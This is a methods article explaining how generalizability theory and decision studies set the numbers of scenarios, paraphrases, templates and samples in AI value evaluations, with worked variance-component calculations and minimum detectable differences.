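# Decision studies for choosing how many scenarios, paraphrases and samples an AI value evaluation needs

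## What a decision study does and the ideas it rests on

A decision study is a calculation, made before the main data are collected, that projects how precise an average score will be. It belongs to generalizability theory, a statistical framework that psychologists built for tests of people. The calculation uses a small pilot to estimate how much scores vary with each condition of a test, such as the choice of questions, their wording, the occasion and the marker. Evaluators of AI models have begun to use the method because, like examiners, they ask a limited set of questions in particular wordings and want a conclusion that also covers the questions they didn't ask.

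Suppose an evaluator of AI values can collect 400 answers from each model. The evaluator could ask 400 scenarios once each, or use 40 scenarios with five wordings of each and two answers to every wording. The averages from the two plans will usually differ in precision. The better plan depends on how much the scenario, the wording and chance each contribute to the variation in answers.

### What varies when a model answers a question about values

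A value evaluation has no answer key. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring cultural values in which each item offers two defensible courses of action, and a model's score is the share of its answers that fall on one side. Such items are easy to produce in bulk. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on over 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between values. Any one set of items is therefore a sample from a very large supply.

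A scenario from *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) shows where the variation enters. Models are told that an outbreak will affect 600 people and must choose between two programmes. One saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of survivors is 200 either way, so the choice shows whether a model prefers certainty or a gamble, and an evaluator can score the sure option as 1 and the gamble as 0. One paraphrase asks for a "response plan" and says that "exactly 200 people will be saved for certain". Another opens with health officials expecting a disease and says that 200 people "will definitely be saved". The numbers and the choice are the same in all three versions. The researchers ran every version 30 times in each condition, at a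 setting that lets answers differ between runs.

The scenario mattered a good deal. After reading extra information about the options, GPT-4o chose the sure option in 87 of 90 runs when a storm threatened municipal equipment, but in only 59 of 90 when the outbreak scenario described outcomes as deaths. Wording also mattered for some models. Chandramouli and Gernand measured how much more often a model chose the sure option when the text described outcomes as gains than when it described them as losses. Without the extra information, that gap differed between the original wording and the two paraphrases by 7 points for the steadiest model and by 50 for the least steady. With 60 runs behind each percentage, noise could explain a difference of a few points but not one of 50.

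A model's verdicts can also vary when the prompt stays the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and found that verdicts changed on 4 to 13% of repeated runs. Small surface edits to the dilemmas flipped 7.5% of verdicts, but most of that is within the noise between identical runs. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, well beyond the noise. An evaluator who ran each version only once could not have told which of these changes had an effect larger than the noise.

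These are mostly older models, and newer ones can be far steadier. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and estimated the guaranteed amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, that amount had a standard deviation below 0.04 tokens between runs, and it barely changed across 37 rewrites of the prompt once the researchers had excluded the most deviant fifth. For Claude Opus 5, the standard deviation was 0.31 tokens and the amount changed by 0.86 tokens across the rewrites. Mikaelson and colleagues think the steady models compute the expected value. Few questions about values can be answered with arithmetic, so these models' steadiness here may not carry over to scenarios about an outbreak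 or a family quarrel.

The type of question also makes a difference. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that, across five wordings of each task, results varied by 9.3% of the mean on a value questionnaire written for people and by 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. Because of these differences, the number of paraphrases should be based on the models and items being evaluated rather than on a fixed rule such as "always use five paraphrases".

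### The score of one answer

In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is the thing that receives the score, here a model (m). A facet is a set of interchangeable conditions of measurement; *Measured or Real?* (2026) gives instruction wording and option order as examples for language models. The facets here are scenarios (s), wordings (w) and samples (r). A sample is one of the answers a model gives when the same prompt is repeated.

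Wordings come in two kinds, templates and paraphrases, which enter the calculations differently. A template is a wording of the instructions that fits every scenario, such as "You are an adviser. Answer A or B." If every scenario appears under every template, the two facets are crossed. A paraphrase rewords one scenario, and a rewording of the outbreak scenario can't be used for the storm scenario, so paraphrases are nested within scenarios. Samples are also nested, since each is one model's reply to one prompt.

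With templates that cross with scenarios, the score X of a single answer is a sum:

X(mswr) = μ + ν(m) + ν(s) + ν(w) + ν(ms) + ν(mw) + ν(sw) + ν(msw) + ν(r)

Here μ is the grand mean over all models, scenarios and templates, and each ν is a departure from it. A model's universe score is its long-run average over every scenario and template that might have come up. The evaluator wants to estimate ν(m), the difference between that score and the average of all models. The terms ν(s) and ν(w) raise or lower all models together. When the outbreak scenario described outcomes as people saved, all six models Chandramouli and Gernand tested took the sure option in at least 88 of 90 runs with extra information. This is a strong scenario effect, but an evaluator learns almost nothing from it about how the models differ.

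The interactions take more explaining.

- Model by scenario, ν(ms): models change order from scenario to scenario. GPT-4o was more cautious than Gemini 2.5 Flash about the storm, with 87 sure choices against 70, and less cautious about the deaths, with 59 against 73.
- Model by template, ν(mw): models change order from template to template, because an instruction moves some of them more than others. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that a change of tone in the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values and another by 0.1.
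- Scenario by template, ν(sw): a template shifts the answers to some scenarios more than to others, in the same way for every model.
- Model by scenario by template, ν(msw): one model reacts to one template on one scenario, in a way that none of the other terms predicts.

The last term, ν(r), is the sampling residual, the difference between one answer and the average of all the answers the same model would give to the same prompt.

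Each of these effects has a variance across the conditions an evaluator might have drawn, called its variance component and written σ²(m), σ²(s), σ²(ms) and so on. The effects are uncorrelated, so the components add up to the total variance of single scores. If σ²(ms) is large, the ranking of models depends heavily on which scenarios are in the set. If σ²(s) is large and σ²(ms) is small, scenarios shift the level of the scores but have little effect on the ranking. Didenko and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which score levels moved by more than 20% of the scale across roles, topics and languages while the order of the models stayed the same. The theory therefore separates the error in ranking models from the error in judging a single model against a threshold.

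For answers scored 0 or 1, the residual is the sampling variance, which is p(1 − p) for a model that picks the sure option with probability p, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains. This is 0.25 for a model that picks each option half the time and 0.09 for one that picks the same option nine times in ten. The component σ²(r) averages this variance over models and prompts, which can differ widely, so it would describe neither Claude Opus 5 nor Grok 4.6 well if both were in the same pool. The chapter also warns that with one answer per prompt, chance, here σ²(r), can't be distinguished from the highest-order interaction, here σ²(msw). Only repeated samples in the pilot can separate the two.

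When an evaluator uses paraphrases instead of templates, some components merge permanently. Each paraphrase belongs to only one scenario, so the evaluator cannot tell from the data whether a wording is unusual in general or only for that scenario. With p for paraphrase, σ²(w) and σ²(sw) merge into σ²(p:s), read "paraphrase within scenario", and σ²(mw) and σ²(msw) merge into σ²(mp:s).

### From one error term to several

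Classical test theory, the older approach, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error, X = T + E. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, compares this with generalizability theory, which splits the error into several terms, X = T + E₁ + E₂ and so on. With a single error term, an evaluator can find out that scores are unreliable but not whether to add scenarios, wordings or samples.

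Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser set out the alternative in a 1963 article subtitled "a liberalization of reliability theory". Harinder Nanda joined them in expanding it into a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Robert Brennan did much to make the theory teachable. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) still called the book the definitive treatment, but too difficult for most beginners. The theory takes its methods from analysis of variance but uses them mainly to estimate how large each source of variation is, whereas an experimenter would usually test whether it exists.

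AI researchers have recently adopted the framework with little change. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies it to five models crossed with four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software setups through which a model receives its tasks). *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) crosses models with the instruments used to elicit their preferences and the outcomes they were asked about.

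### The pilot and the decision study

Brennan divides the work into two studies. The generalizability study, or G study, is a pilot that collects real answers under a modest number of conditions and estimates the variance components, using methods a later section covers. The decision study, or D study, takes those components as given and computes how precise an average would be for any planned number of scenarios, wordings and samples, without collecting more answers. Brennan marks planned numbers with a prime, so a pilot might have n(s) = 30 scenarios and the evaluation itself n′(s) = 400.

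The distinction matters because the components describe single answers, while decisions rest on averages. One pilot can therefore serve many decision studies, including studies of designs that differ from its own. Brennan recommends a fully crossed pilot with many conditions of each facet. An evaluator can add components from crossed data to work out what a nested design would give, but cannot separate components that a nested pilot has already merged. In practice the distinction is often less clear, because the only available data may come from an evaluation somebody has already run. The formulas still work, but there are fewer designs to choose from.

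The projection divides each variance component by the planned number of conditions of every facet it involves. It leaves σ²(m) unchanged because averaging over more scenarios does not make models more alike.

Brennan's example is an imaginary writing test in which people answer essay questions and raters mark the essays. The pilot gives variance components of 0.25 for persons, 0.15 for person by question, 0.04 for person by rater and 0.12 for the residual. With three questions and two raters, the person-by-question part falls to 0.15/3 = 0.05, the person-by-rater part to 0.04/2 = 0.02 and the residual to 0.12/6 = 0.02. Their sum, 0.09, is the error in ranking people. Reliability is the variance between persons divided by the sum of that variance and the error, which gives 0.25/0.34, or 0.74.

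The example also shows how using a single error term can overstate the reliability of a longer test. If the examiner doubles the questions to six, the Spearman–Brown formula, the classical tool for projecting the reliability of a longer test, predicts 0.85, while the division rule gives 0.82. Spearman–Brown halves all the error, but extra questions don't reduce the 0.02 that comes from raters ranking people differently. The discrepancy is small here because the raters largely agree. It would be large for an evaluation that keeps adding scenarios under one template when models react to that template in different ways.

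Repeated samples tend to add little because the rule divides the residual variance by the numbers of scenarios, wordings and samples multiplied together, so using more scenarios and wordings already shrinks it. Didenko and colleagues cite a fitted model by Žatuchin in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised the reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Applied to the 400 answers, the rule gives these divisors when the wordings are templates:

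| Component | 400 scenarios, 1 template, 1 sample | 40 scenarios, 5 templates, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(m) | 1 | 1 |
| σ²(s) and σ²(ms) | 400 | 40 |
| σ²(w) and σ²(mw) | 1 | 5 |
| σ²(sw) and σ²(msw) | 400 | 200 |
| σ²(r) | 400 | 400 |

Both plans divide the chance variation between samples by 400, so it does not affect the comparison. The plans differ mainly in how much they reduce the scenario and template components. The 400-scenario plan divides the scenario components by 400 instead of 40, but it leaves the template components at full size, and adding scenarios would not reduce them. If the pilot finds that the ranking of models changes from template to template, the 40-scenario plan may well be the better choice.

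With paraphrases there is no such trade-off. Each scenario has its own wordings, so the rule divides the paraphrase components by the total number of wordings, which is 400 in the 400-scenario plan and 200 in the 40-scenario plan. The larger plan is at least as precise on every component, and the only advantage of the smaller one is that nobody has to write 360 more good scenarios.

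## Stating the decision and the conditions the score must cover

The choice between 400 scenarios and 40 depended on template effects, which count as error only if the evaluator wants a claim that holds beyond one template. An evaluator who will only ever use a single template can ignore them, which removes the case for 40 scenarios. The evaluator has to first write down the set of conditions over which the claim should hold, called the universe of generalization, because a pilot can't determine it. Brennan calls this perhaps the most important consideration in a decision study.

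### The decision and the thing being scored

Suppose a health agency is considering a model for an emergency advice line. It might write: "We will use this model if it recommends the sure option in at least 70% of cases. This rate should hold for emergencies like those our staff handle, however callers word them, under our system prompt and temperature setting." A system prompt is the instruction an operator places before every conversation, and temperature controls how much answers vary between runs.

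With this statement, the agency commits to judging one model against a threshold. An agency that wanted the most cautious of six candidate models would need to rank them instead. The two decisions involve different errors, which the next section explains.

The statement should also define what is being scored. Stanford AIMS Lab treats the subject of a knowledge test as a single model, but the subject of an agent benchmark as a model together with its scaffold, because the scaffold contributes to performance. The agency is scoring a model under one system prompt, so its result may not hold for the same model under another operator's prompt. The statement should also give the model's version, provider and date. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes all three in a minimum reporting checklist.

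Generalizability theory lets the investigator choose the universe of conditions. In Brennan's writing test, one investigator might accept only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters, while another cares about high school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but a reader who cares about high school teachers will find little use for the first investigator's results and needs to be able to see why.

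### "These 200 scenarios" and "scenarios of this kind"

A score of 62% on 200 scenarios can support the claim that the model chooses the sure option 62% of the time on those 200 scenarios, or the broader claim that it does so on scenarios of that kind. The intended claim depends on which scenarios the evaluator would accept if the evaluation were repeated. The scenario facet is fixed if the evaluator would use the same 200 again, and random if 200 new ones would do just as well. "Random" here describes the claim, not how the scenarios were chosen. Evaluators rarely draw scenarios at random, so they have to argue that their set resembles a random draw.

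Brennan shows how much the choice matters with the data from the writing test. The reliability is 0.74 for an investigator who would use new questions next time, and 0.88 for one who would keep the same three questions and change only the raters. The test is the same, but the second investigator is making a narrower claim and can't infer anything about how people would do on other questions. An evaluator can't fix every facet, because every repetition would then be identical and the error would be zero by definition. For AI models, samples are the natural facet to leave random, since few people want a claim about one particular batch of answers.

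The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the same distinction to AI benchmarks in its February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators often report a single percentage without making clear which one they mean.

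The two need different intervals because they have different sources of error. Take a model that picks the sure option 90% of the time on half of the 200 scenarios and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. The variance between samples is 0.09 and the variance between scenarios is 0.16. For the narrow claim only the first matters. For the broad claim the evaluator must add the luck of which scenarios got into the set. The 95% intervals come out like this:

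| Claim | One answer per scenario | Ten answers per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| On these 200 scenarios | ±4.2 points | ±1.3 points |
| On scenarios of this kind | ±6.9 points | ±5.7 points |

Collecting ten times as many answers makes the narrow claim very precise but barely improves the precision of the broad one. An evaluator who repeats each prompt many times and then describes "the model's values" in general is reporting the first row's interval for the second row's claim.

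In NIST's results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual shortcut, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that estimates how much questions differ. These models narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions.

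How much the two claims differ depends on the questions. NIST compares two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, models answered repeated questions more consistently than on a task about logical fallacies, but their performance varied more from question to question. For the table problems, repeated answers would therefore quickly reduce uncertainty about the narrow claim while leaving more doubt about the broad one.

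Most value evaluations need the broad claim. *Validity*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook, says that "we almost never care about those particular items" and that we report a score because we expect it to generalize. *Safety Under Scaffolding* treats both its scaffolds and its benchmarks as random because its question is whether a model's position would hold if either changed. Fixing a facet makes sense when its list of conditions is complete. Messing, for example, keeps the twelve hazard categories of a safety benchmark fixed and treats the test items within them as random.

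The broad claim still needs a boundary, and how the scenarios were made usually sets it. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built 50 clinical dilemmas in which both recommendations are medically reasonable and neither is better on every value. Physicians reviewed 110 candidates and rejected 60. "Scenarios of this kind" therefore means dilemmas that would pass the same filter, which are very different from everyday medical advice. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, is a good model for the wording. It treats writing tasks as random but restricts the universe, and its claims, to timed tasks of the type used in one exam. A supplement reports the version that treats tasks as fixed.

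An interval cannot show that the boundary is in the wrong place. Messing's example is a toxicity benchmark that covers slurs but omits coded hate speech, and so gives precise estimates of an incomplete domain. If the agency's staff write scenarios only about floods and storms, more of these scenarios will not show how the model handles an outbreak.

### What qualifies as a paraphrase

The agency's claim covers emergencies "however a caller words them", so the evaluation needs several wordings that all ask the same question. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing generative AI, distinguishes a shift in the quantity being estimated from a shift in the estimate of an unchanged quantity. Only the second kind of shift belongs in an error term. If a rewording changes what the question is about, the difference in scores is a result about a different question.

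Messing gives five conditions for treating wordings as equivalent. Applied to the outbreak scenario, they would mean the following.

- Same task: every version asks the model to choose a programme. A version that asks it to rate both programmes is a different task.
- Same content: the 600 people, the 200 saved and the one-in-three chance all stay.
- Same answer format: if one version asks for A or B, they all do.
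- Same reasoning level: no version tells the model to think step by step unless they all do.
- Same scoring mode: the evaluator turns every response into a score in the same way.

The condition on answer format matters because the same model's results can differ greatly between formats. Didenko and colleagues cite results from STONIC, another value benchmark, in which the same model's value profiles from a questionnaire and from free-text completions had a median rank correlation of 0.04 across 14 cases.

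In Messing's test on MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, one prompt template omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the error variance of the average from 2.7% to 70%. A decision study run on such data would lead the evaluator to add many more templates, when restoring the missing instruction would fix the problem. Evaluators can easily guard against this by counting the unreadable answers for each template before estimating anything.

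*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) departs from the condition on reasoning by treating plain prompts, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that imitate document retrieval as draws from one universe of commonly used strategies. This makes sense if the claim is about models however people prompt them. But the agency will use only one strategy, so this approach would count differences between strategies as error even though its callers would never encounter them.

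Paraphrasing a scenario carries an extra risk, because changing its details can change whether it tests the value. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models which to shelter first from the rain, a dog or a watercolour. Its instructions required the rewriter to keep the setting, the numbers, the exposure time, the order of the two options and which side waits, and not to add hazards, moral rules or a third option. Separate checks covered equivalence of meaning, preservation of the constraints, natural English and substantive changes in wording. The last check matters because near-copies make any model look consistent. The researchers also read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. Four models showed no reliable shift under the accepted paraphrases, and the paper rightly limits this finding to the rewrites it tested.

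The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it preserves meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios by editing a few words, or even a single letter. In one scenario, a person pays off debts before "buying things for themselves". When those words were changed to "buying food for their children", people's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rating moved from 3.7 to 3.81. An evaluator who accepted wordings as paraphrases because the model rated them alike would have accepted this pair, so the check on meaning has to come before anybody looks at the scores.

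van Nuenen and Sachdeva used small edits of another kind, such as removing a background sentence or turning a sunny day into a rainy one. These change content, so they produce a closely related scenario rather than a paraphrase. Whether a detail is morally irrelevant also depends on the story, and rain is the whole problem for the dog and the watercolour.

Human review helps but is not decisive. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two trained annotators checked 202 paraphrased value scenarios. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.60 on whether a scenario was believable and 0.53 on whether it suited the intended value. Because agreement was only moderate, a single reviewer's approval is weak evidence, and dropping disputed paraphrases is safer than letting them inflate the wording component.

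A study can also underestimate the effect of wording. Messing used a language model to write the prompt variants and warns that they may resemble each other more than wordings different people would choose. If so, the estimated effect is a lower bound. For the advice line, a few real callers' phrasings would be more useful than another batch of generated ones.

Option order should not be part of the wording facet. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) kept the answers in their original order while rewording the questions, so that only the phrasing changed. Order can have a large effect: Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the same slot up to 91.67% of the time. A two-option item has only two orders, so the evaluator can run both and average the results, with no untested orders left to generalize to.

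### Paraphrases of one scenario and templates for all

The pilot's records must show whether each wording belongs to one scenario or to all of them. Messing reworded an instruction and applied each version to every item, so those wordings are templates. The rewrites of the dog scenario are paraphrases, because they belong to that scenario alone. Chandak and colleagues also paraphrased their clinical cases, and they compared the paraphrases with identical reruns and with versions whose meaning they had reversed.

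Mistakes often start with how paraphrases are labelled in the spreadsheet. If every scenario has five paraphrases numbered 1 to 5, software will estimate an effect for "wording 3" across all scenarios. But wording 3 of the outbreak scenario is unrelated to wording 3 of the storm scenario, so this effect will tend towards zero, and the evaluator may conclude that wording doesn't matter. Giving each paraphrase its own label prevents this.

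If an evaluator has every scenario rewritten in both a formal and a casual tone, tone is crossed with scenarios, just as a template would be. The wording differs between scenarios, but the same two tones apply to all of them. Several formal rewrites of one scenario would still be paraphrases, nested in that scenario and tone.

Adding scenarios reduces paraphrase error but not template error, so an evaluator who mistakes templates for paraphrases will overestimate how much a larger set of scenarios will reduce error. Brennan's writing test shows the same effect with raters. Giving each question its own two raters, instead of using the same two throughout, raises reliability from 0.74 to 0.76 because the score then averages over the quirks of six raters rather than two.

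### Temperature, system prompt and language

Messing treats temperature as fixed. Temperature is a discrete choice, not a sample from a population, and its effects are not linear, so results at 0.7 don't predict results at 1.2. The agency should test at the temperature it will use. If users can set their own, it can test several settings and average the results with stated weights, which covers those settings without treating them as a random sample.

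For one-letter answers, a model at temperature 0 gives its most probable answer, even if that answer is only slightly more likely than the others. A model that picks the sure option 60% of the time on every scenario at temperature 1 would score 100% at temperature 0. Didenko and colleagues recount a true/false example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4, and shifted its expected value from 2/3 to 3/4. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical answers. In one test they cite, 1,000 runs at that setting produced 80 different completions. Chandak and colleagues instead asked each model about each case ten times at temperature 1.

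Whether to treat the system prompt as fixed or random depends on who will write it. An operator with one prompt should treat it as fixed. Chandak and colleagues did this, telling every model to advise as an experienced physician, so their results describe models in that role. A developer whose model will serve thousands of operators can't list their prompts and has good reason to treat them as random. System prompts then act as templates, crossed with scenarios, and a claim about operators in general needs more than one or two of them. Messing groups the system prompt with temperature among the researcher's fixed choices. This is simpler, but it limits the developer's claim to one operator.

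Language is usually better treated as fixed. Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models the same items in English and in a paired Russian translation, but results in those two languages don't support conclusions about a third, such as Swahili. A deployer generally knows which languages its users write in and can report a score for each, which also shows whether a model meets the threshold in one language but not in another. Treating language as random suits a developer who wants to claim that a model's values hold across languages in general and who can test enough languages to estimate how much scores vary between them.

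## Error in ranking models and error in judging one model against a threshold

Suppose two models would choose the sure option 72% and 66% of the time across every emergency the health agency might have written. By chance, the agency's 200 scenarios favour the sure option, and both models score five points too high, at 77% and 71%. The gap between them is still six points, so an agency that wants the more cautious model picks the right one. An agency that requires at least 70% approves both, although the second model should have failed with its true rate of 66%.

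Generalizability theory therefore uses two error terms. Relative error (δ) is error in a model's standing among models tested under the same conditions. Absolute error (Δ) is error in a model's score itself.

### Which effects cancel

When every model faces the same scenarios and templates, a model's average score is

X̄(m) = μ + ν(m) + ν(S) + ν(W) + ν(mS) + ν(mW) + ν(SW) + ν(mSW) + ν(R)

A capital letter marks an average over the conditions in the evaluation, so ν(S) is the mean of the scenario effects in the set. The universe score is μ + ν(m). Absolute error is the difference between the average score and the universe score, which leaves all seven other terms:

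Δ(m) = ν(S) + ν(W) + ν(mS) + ν(mW) + ν(SW) + ν(mSW) + ν(R)

A ranking depends only on how far each model is from the group mean. Over all models, the interactions with the model and the sampling residual average to zero, so the group mean is μ + ν(S) + ν(W) + ν(SW). Subtracting it from each model's score removes everything the models share. What remains is ν(m), the model's true standing, plus the relative error:

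δ(m) = ν(mS) + ν(mW) + ν(mSW) + ν(R)

The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add, each divided by the planned number of conditions:

σ²(δ) = σ²(ms)/n′(s) + σ²(mw)/n′(w) + σ²(msw)/[n′(s)n′(w)] + σ²(r)/[n′(s)n′(w)n′(r)]

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(s)/n′(s) + σ²(w)/n′(w) + σ²(sw)/[n′(s)n′(w)]

With paraphrases, the relative error variance σ²(δ) is the sum of σ²(ms)/n′(s), σ²(mp:s)/[n′(s)n′(p)] and the same residual term with n′(p) in place of n′(w). The absolute error variance is σ²(δ) plus σ²(s)/n′(s) and σ²(p:s)/[n′(s)n′(p)].

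The generalizability coefficient, σ²(m)/[σ²(m) + σ²(δ)], uses relative error, and the index of dependability, Φ = σ²(m)/[σ²(m) + σ²(Δ)], uses absolute error. Φ is never larger than the generalizability coefficient because σ²(Δ) is never smaller than σ²(δ).

Lee and Harris (2025) point out in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that classical reliability coefficients reflect relative error because they are based on correlations. Cronbach's alpha, the most widely used, equals the generalizability coefficient when every model answers the same scenarios and nothing else varies. An evaluator who reports alpha to support a claim about a safety threshold is therefore using relative error when the claim requires absolute error.

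Which of the two errors matters can change the design. If one template makes every model about five points more cautious than another does, the ranking is the same under both. But if the agency uses only one template, a claim about a model's level of caution across templates will be off by roughly that much. A lenient judge has the same effect. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, one judge awards 4s and 5s where another awards 2s and 3s, which distorts the level of the scores even if both rank the models identically.

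### Brennan's writing test in full

The writing test has seven variance components, but the earlier calculation used only the four that affect the ranking. The table gives all seven, both for a single mark and for a person's average mark over three questions and two raters. Its last two columns show each component's role when questions and raters are both random and when the questions are fixed.

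| Component | Single mark | Divisor | Average mark | Both facets random | Questions fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | signal | signal |
| Question | 0.06 | 3 | 0.02 | absolute error | no part |
| Rater | 0.02 | 2 | 0.01 | absolute error | absolute error |
| Person × question | 0.15 | 3 | 0.05 | both errors | signal |
| Person × rater | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 | both errors | both errors |
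| Question × rater | 0.00 | 6 | 0.00 | absolute error | absolute error |
| Residual | 0.12 | 6 | 0.02 | both errors | both errors |

When both facets are random, relative error variance is 0.09, so the generalizability coefficient is 0.25/0.34 = 0.74. Absolute error variance also includes 0.02 for questions and 0.01 for raters, so it totals 0.12 and Φ is 0.25/0.37 = 0.68.

The square roots of the error variances are standard errors in the units of the marks, 0.30 for relative error and 0.35 for absolute error. Brennan uses the absolute standard error to form a 68% confidence interval of ±0.35 around a person's average mark. A 95% interval would be ±0.68. The standard deviation of the universe scores is only 0.5, so even with six marks per person the test gives little information about any one person's position on the scale.

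The last column shows why the coefficient is higher for an investigator who keeps the same three questions. A person's particular strength on those questions is then part of what the test measures, so the person-by-question variance moves from the error to the signal. The signal rises to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, relative error falls to 0.04, and the first coefficient becomes 0.30/0.34 = 0.88. The denominator is still 0.34 because fixing a facet only reassigns existing variance between signal and relative error. The question effect of 0.02 drops out because every repetition would contain the same hard or easy questions. This leaves absolute error at 0.05 and Φ at 0.30/0.35 = 0.86.

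*Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) gives the general rule. A component belongs to the signal if it involves the object of measurement and no random facet. It belongs to absolute error if it involves at least one random facet, and it also belongs to relative error if it involves the object of measurement as well.

If an agency will only ever use one template, the rule moves σ²(mw) into the signal and removes σ²(w). The evaluation then measures caution under that template. The coefficients rise even though the data haven't changed, so evaluators need to check that two published coefficients treat the same facets as fixed before comparing them.

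### The smallest detectable difference between two models

When two models share their scenarios and templates, the shared effects drop out of the difference between their scores. Each model still has its own relative error, so the variance of the difference is 2σ²(δ). Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks on which language models mark the answers, turns this into a minimum detectable difference:

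MDD = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

For the writing test this is 1.96 × √0.18 = 0.83 marks. The typical (root mean square) true difference between two people is √2 × 0.5 = 0.71 marks. The test therefore can't reliably separate a typical pair, even though a coefficient of 0.74 sounds respectable.

Suppose the agency's pilot, run with its one fixed template and with each answer scored 0 or 1, gives σ²(s) = 0.06, σ²(ms) = 0.02 and σ²(r) = 0.10. With 200 shared scenarios and one answer to each, σ²(δ) is 0.12/200 = 0.0006 and the minimum detectable difference is 6.8 percentage points. The six-point gap between the two models at the start of this section is slightly smaller, so although the agency picked the right model, its data would not have justified much confidence in the choice.

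If each model answers its own set of scenarios, one set can be easier than the other, and the scenario effects no longer cancel. The variance of the difference is then 2σ²(Δ), with σ²(s) back in the sum:

| Minimum detectable difference | One answer per scenario | Ten answers per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Both models answer the same 200 scenarios | 6.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Each model answers its own 200 scenarios | 8.3 points | 5.9 points |

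The loss is larger with ten answers because repeated sampling removes most of the chance variation, leaving scenario effects as the main source of error.

Evaluators can easily compare two models on different scenarios by accident. A team may compare a new model with a score published for an earlier version of the scenario set. Refusals can have the same effect. If one model declines 30 scenarios, another declines a different 30, and the evaluator drops the missing answers, the two averages cover different scenarios. Comparing the models only on scenarios that both answered restores the cancellation, but the conclusion then applies only to emergencies on which neither model refuses.

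When models share scenarios and one fixed template, the evaluator can also calculate the standard error of the difference between two models directly, without variance components. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each scenario, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of scenarios. The result is specific to that pair, whereas 2σ²(δ) is an average over all pairs. Two models from the same developer may react similarly to scenarios, which would make them easier to separate than the average suggests.

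The multiplier of 1.96 suits one comparison planned in advance. It limits the risk of calling two equal models different, but a true difference equal to the minimum detectable size will be detected only half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires a multiplier of 2.8, which raises the agency's 6.8 points to 9.7. Ranking six models involves 15 pairs, and keeping the overall risk of a false difference at 5% requires a multiplier of about 2.94 with the simplest correction. Anand considers the normal approximation acceptable for about 20 items or more and recommends a t quantile, which is larger, for smaller sets.

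Published differences are often smaller than an evaluation can detect. Anand estimated the components for 42 systems (14 models, each under three prompt configurations) on four sets of open-ended questions. With 30 questions and a single judge, the minimum detectable difference was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median of 60 improvements claimed in published papers was 0.28 points. For MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, all 17 claimed improvements were below the 0.54 points that Anand calculated for its full set of 80 questions. The comparison isn't exact, because those papers used their own judges and marking instructions, and MT-Bench's own instructions gave a somewhat smaller detectable difference than Anand's generic ones. These benchmarks also measure the quality of answers, so the formula carries over to value evaluations but the figures don't.

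### One model against a threshold

A pilot for ranking needs several models, because σ²(ms) measures how much models differ in how they respond to scenarios. A threshold study needs only the model that the agency wants to use.

Data from a single model can't separate the scenario effect ν(s) from the interaction ν(ms), because both change only when the scenario changes. The agency needs only the sum of their variances, because absolute error divides both σ²(s) and σ²(ms) by n′(s). The variance of the model's scores between scenarios already includes both components, just as the variance between templates includes both σ²(w) and σ²(mw).

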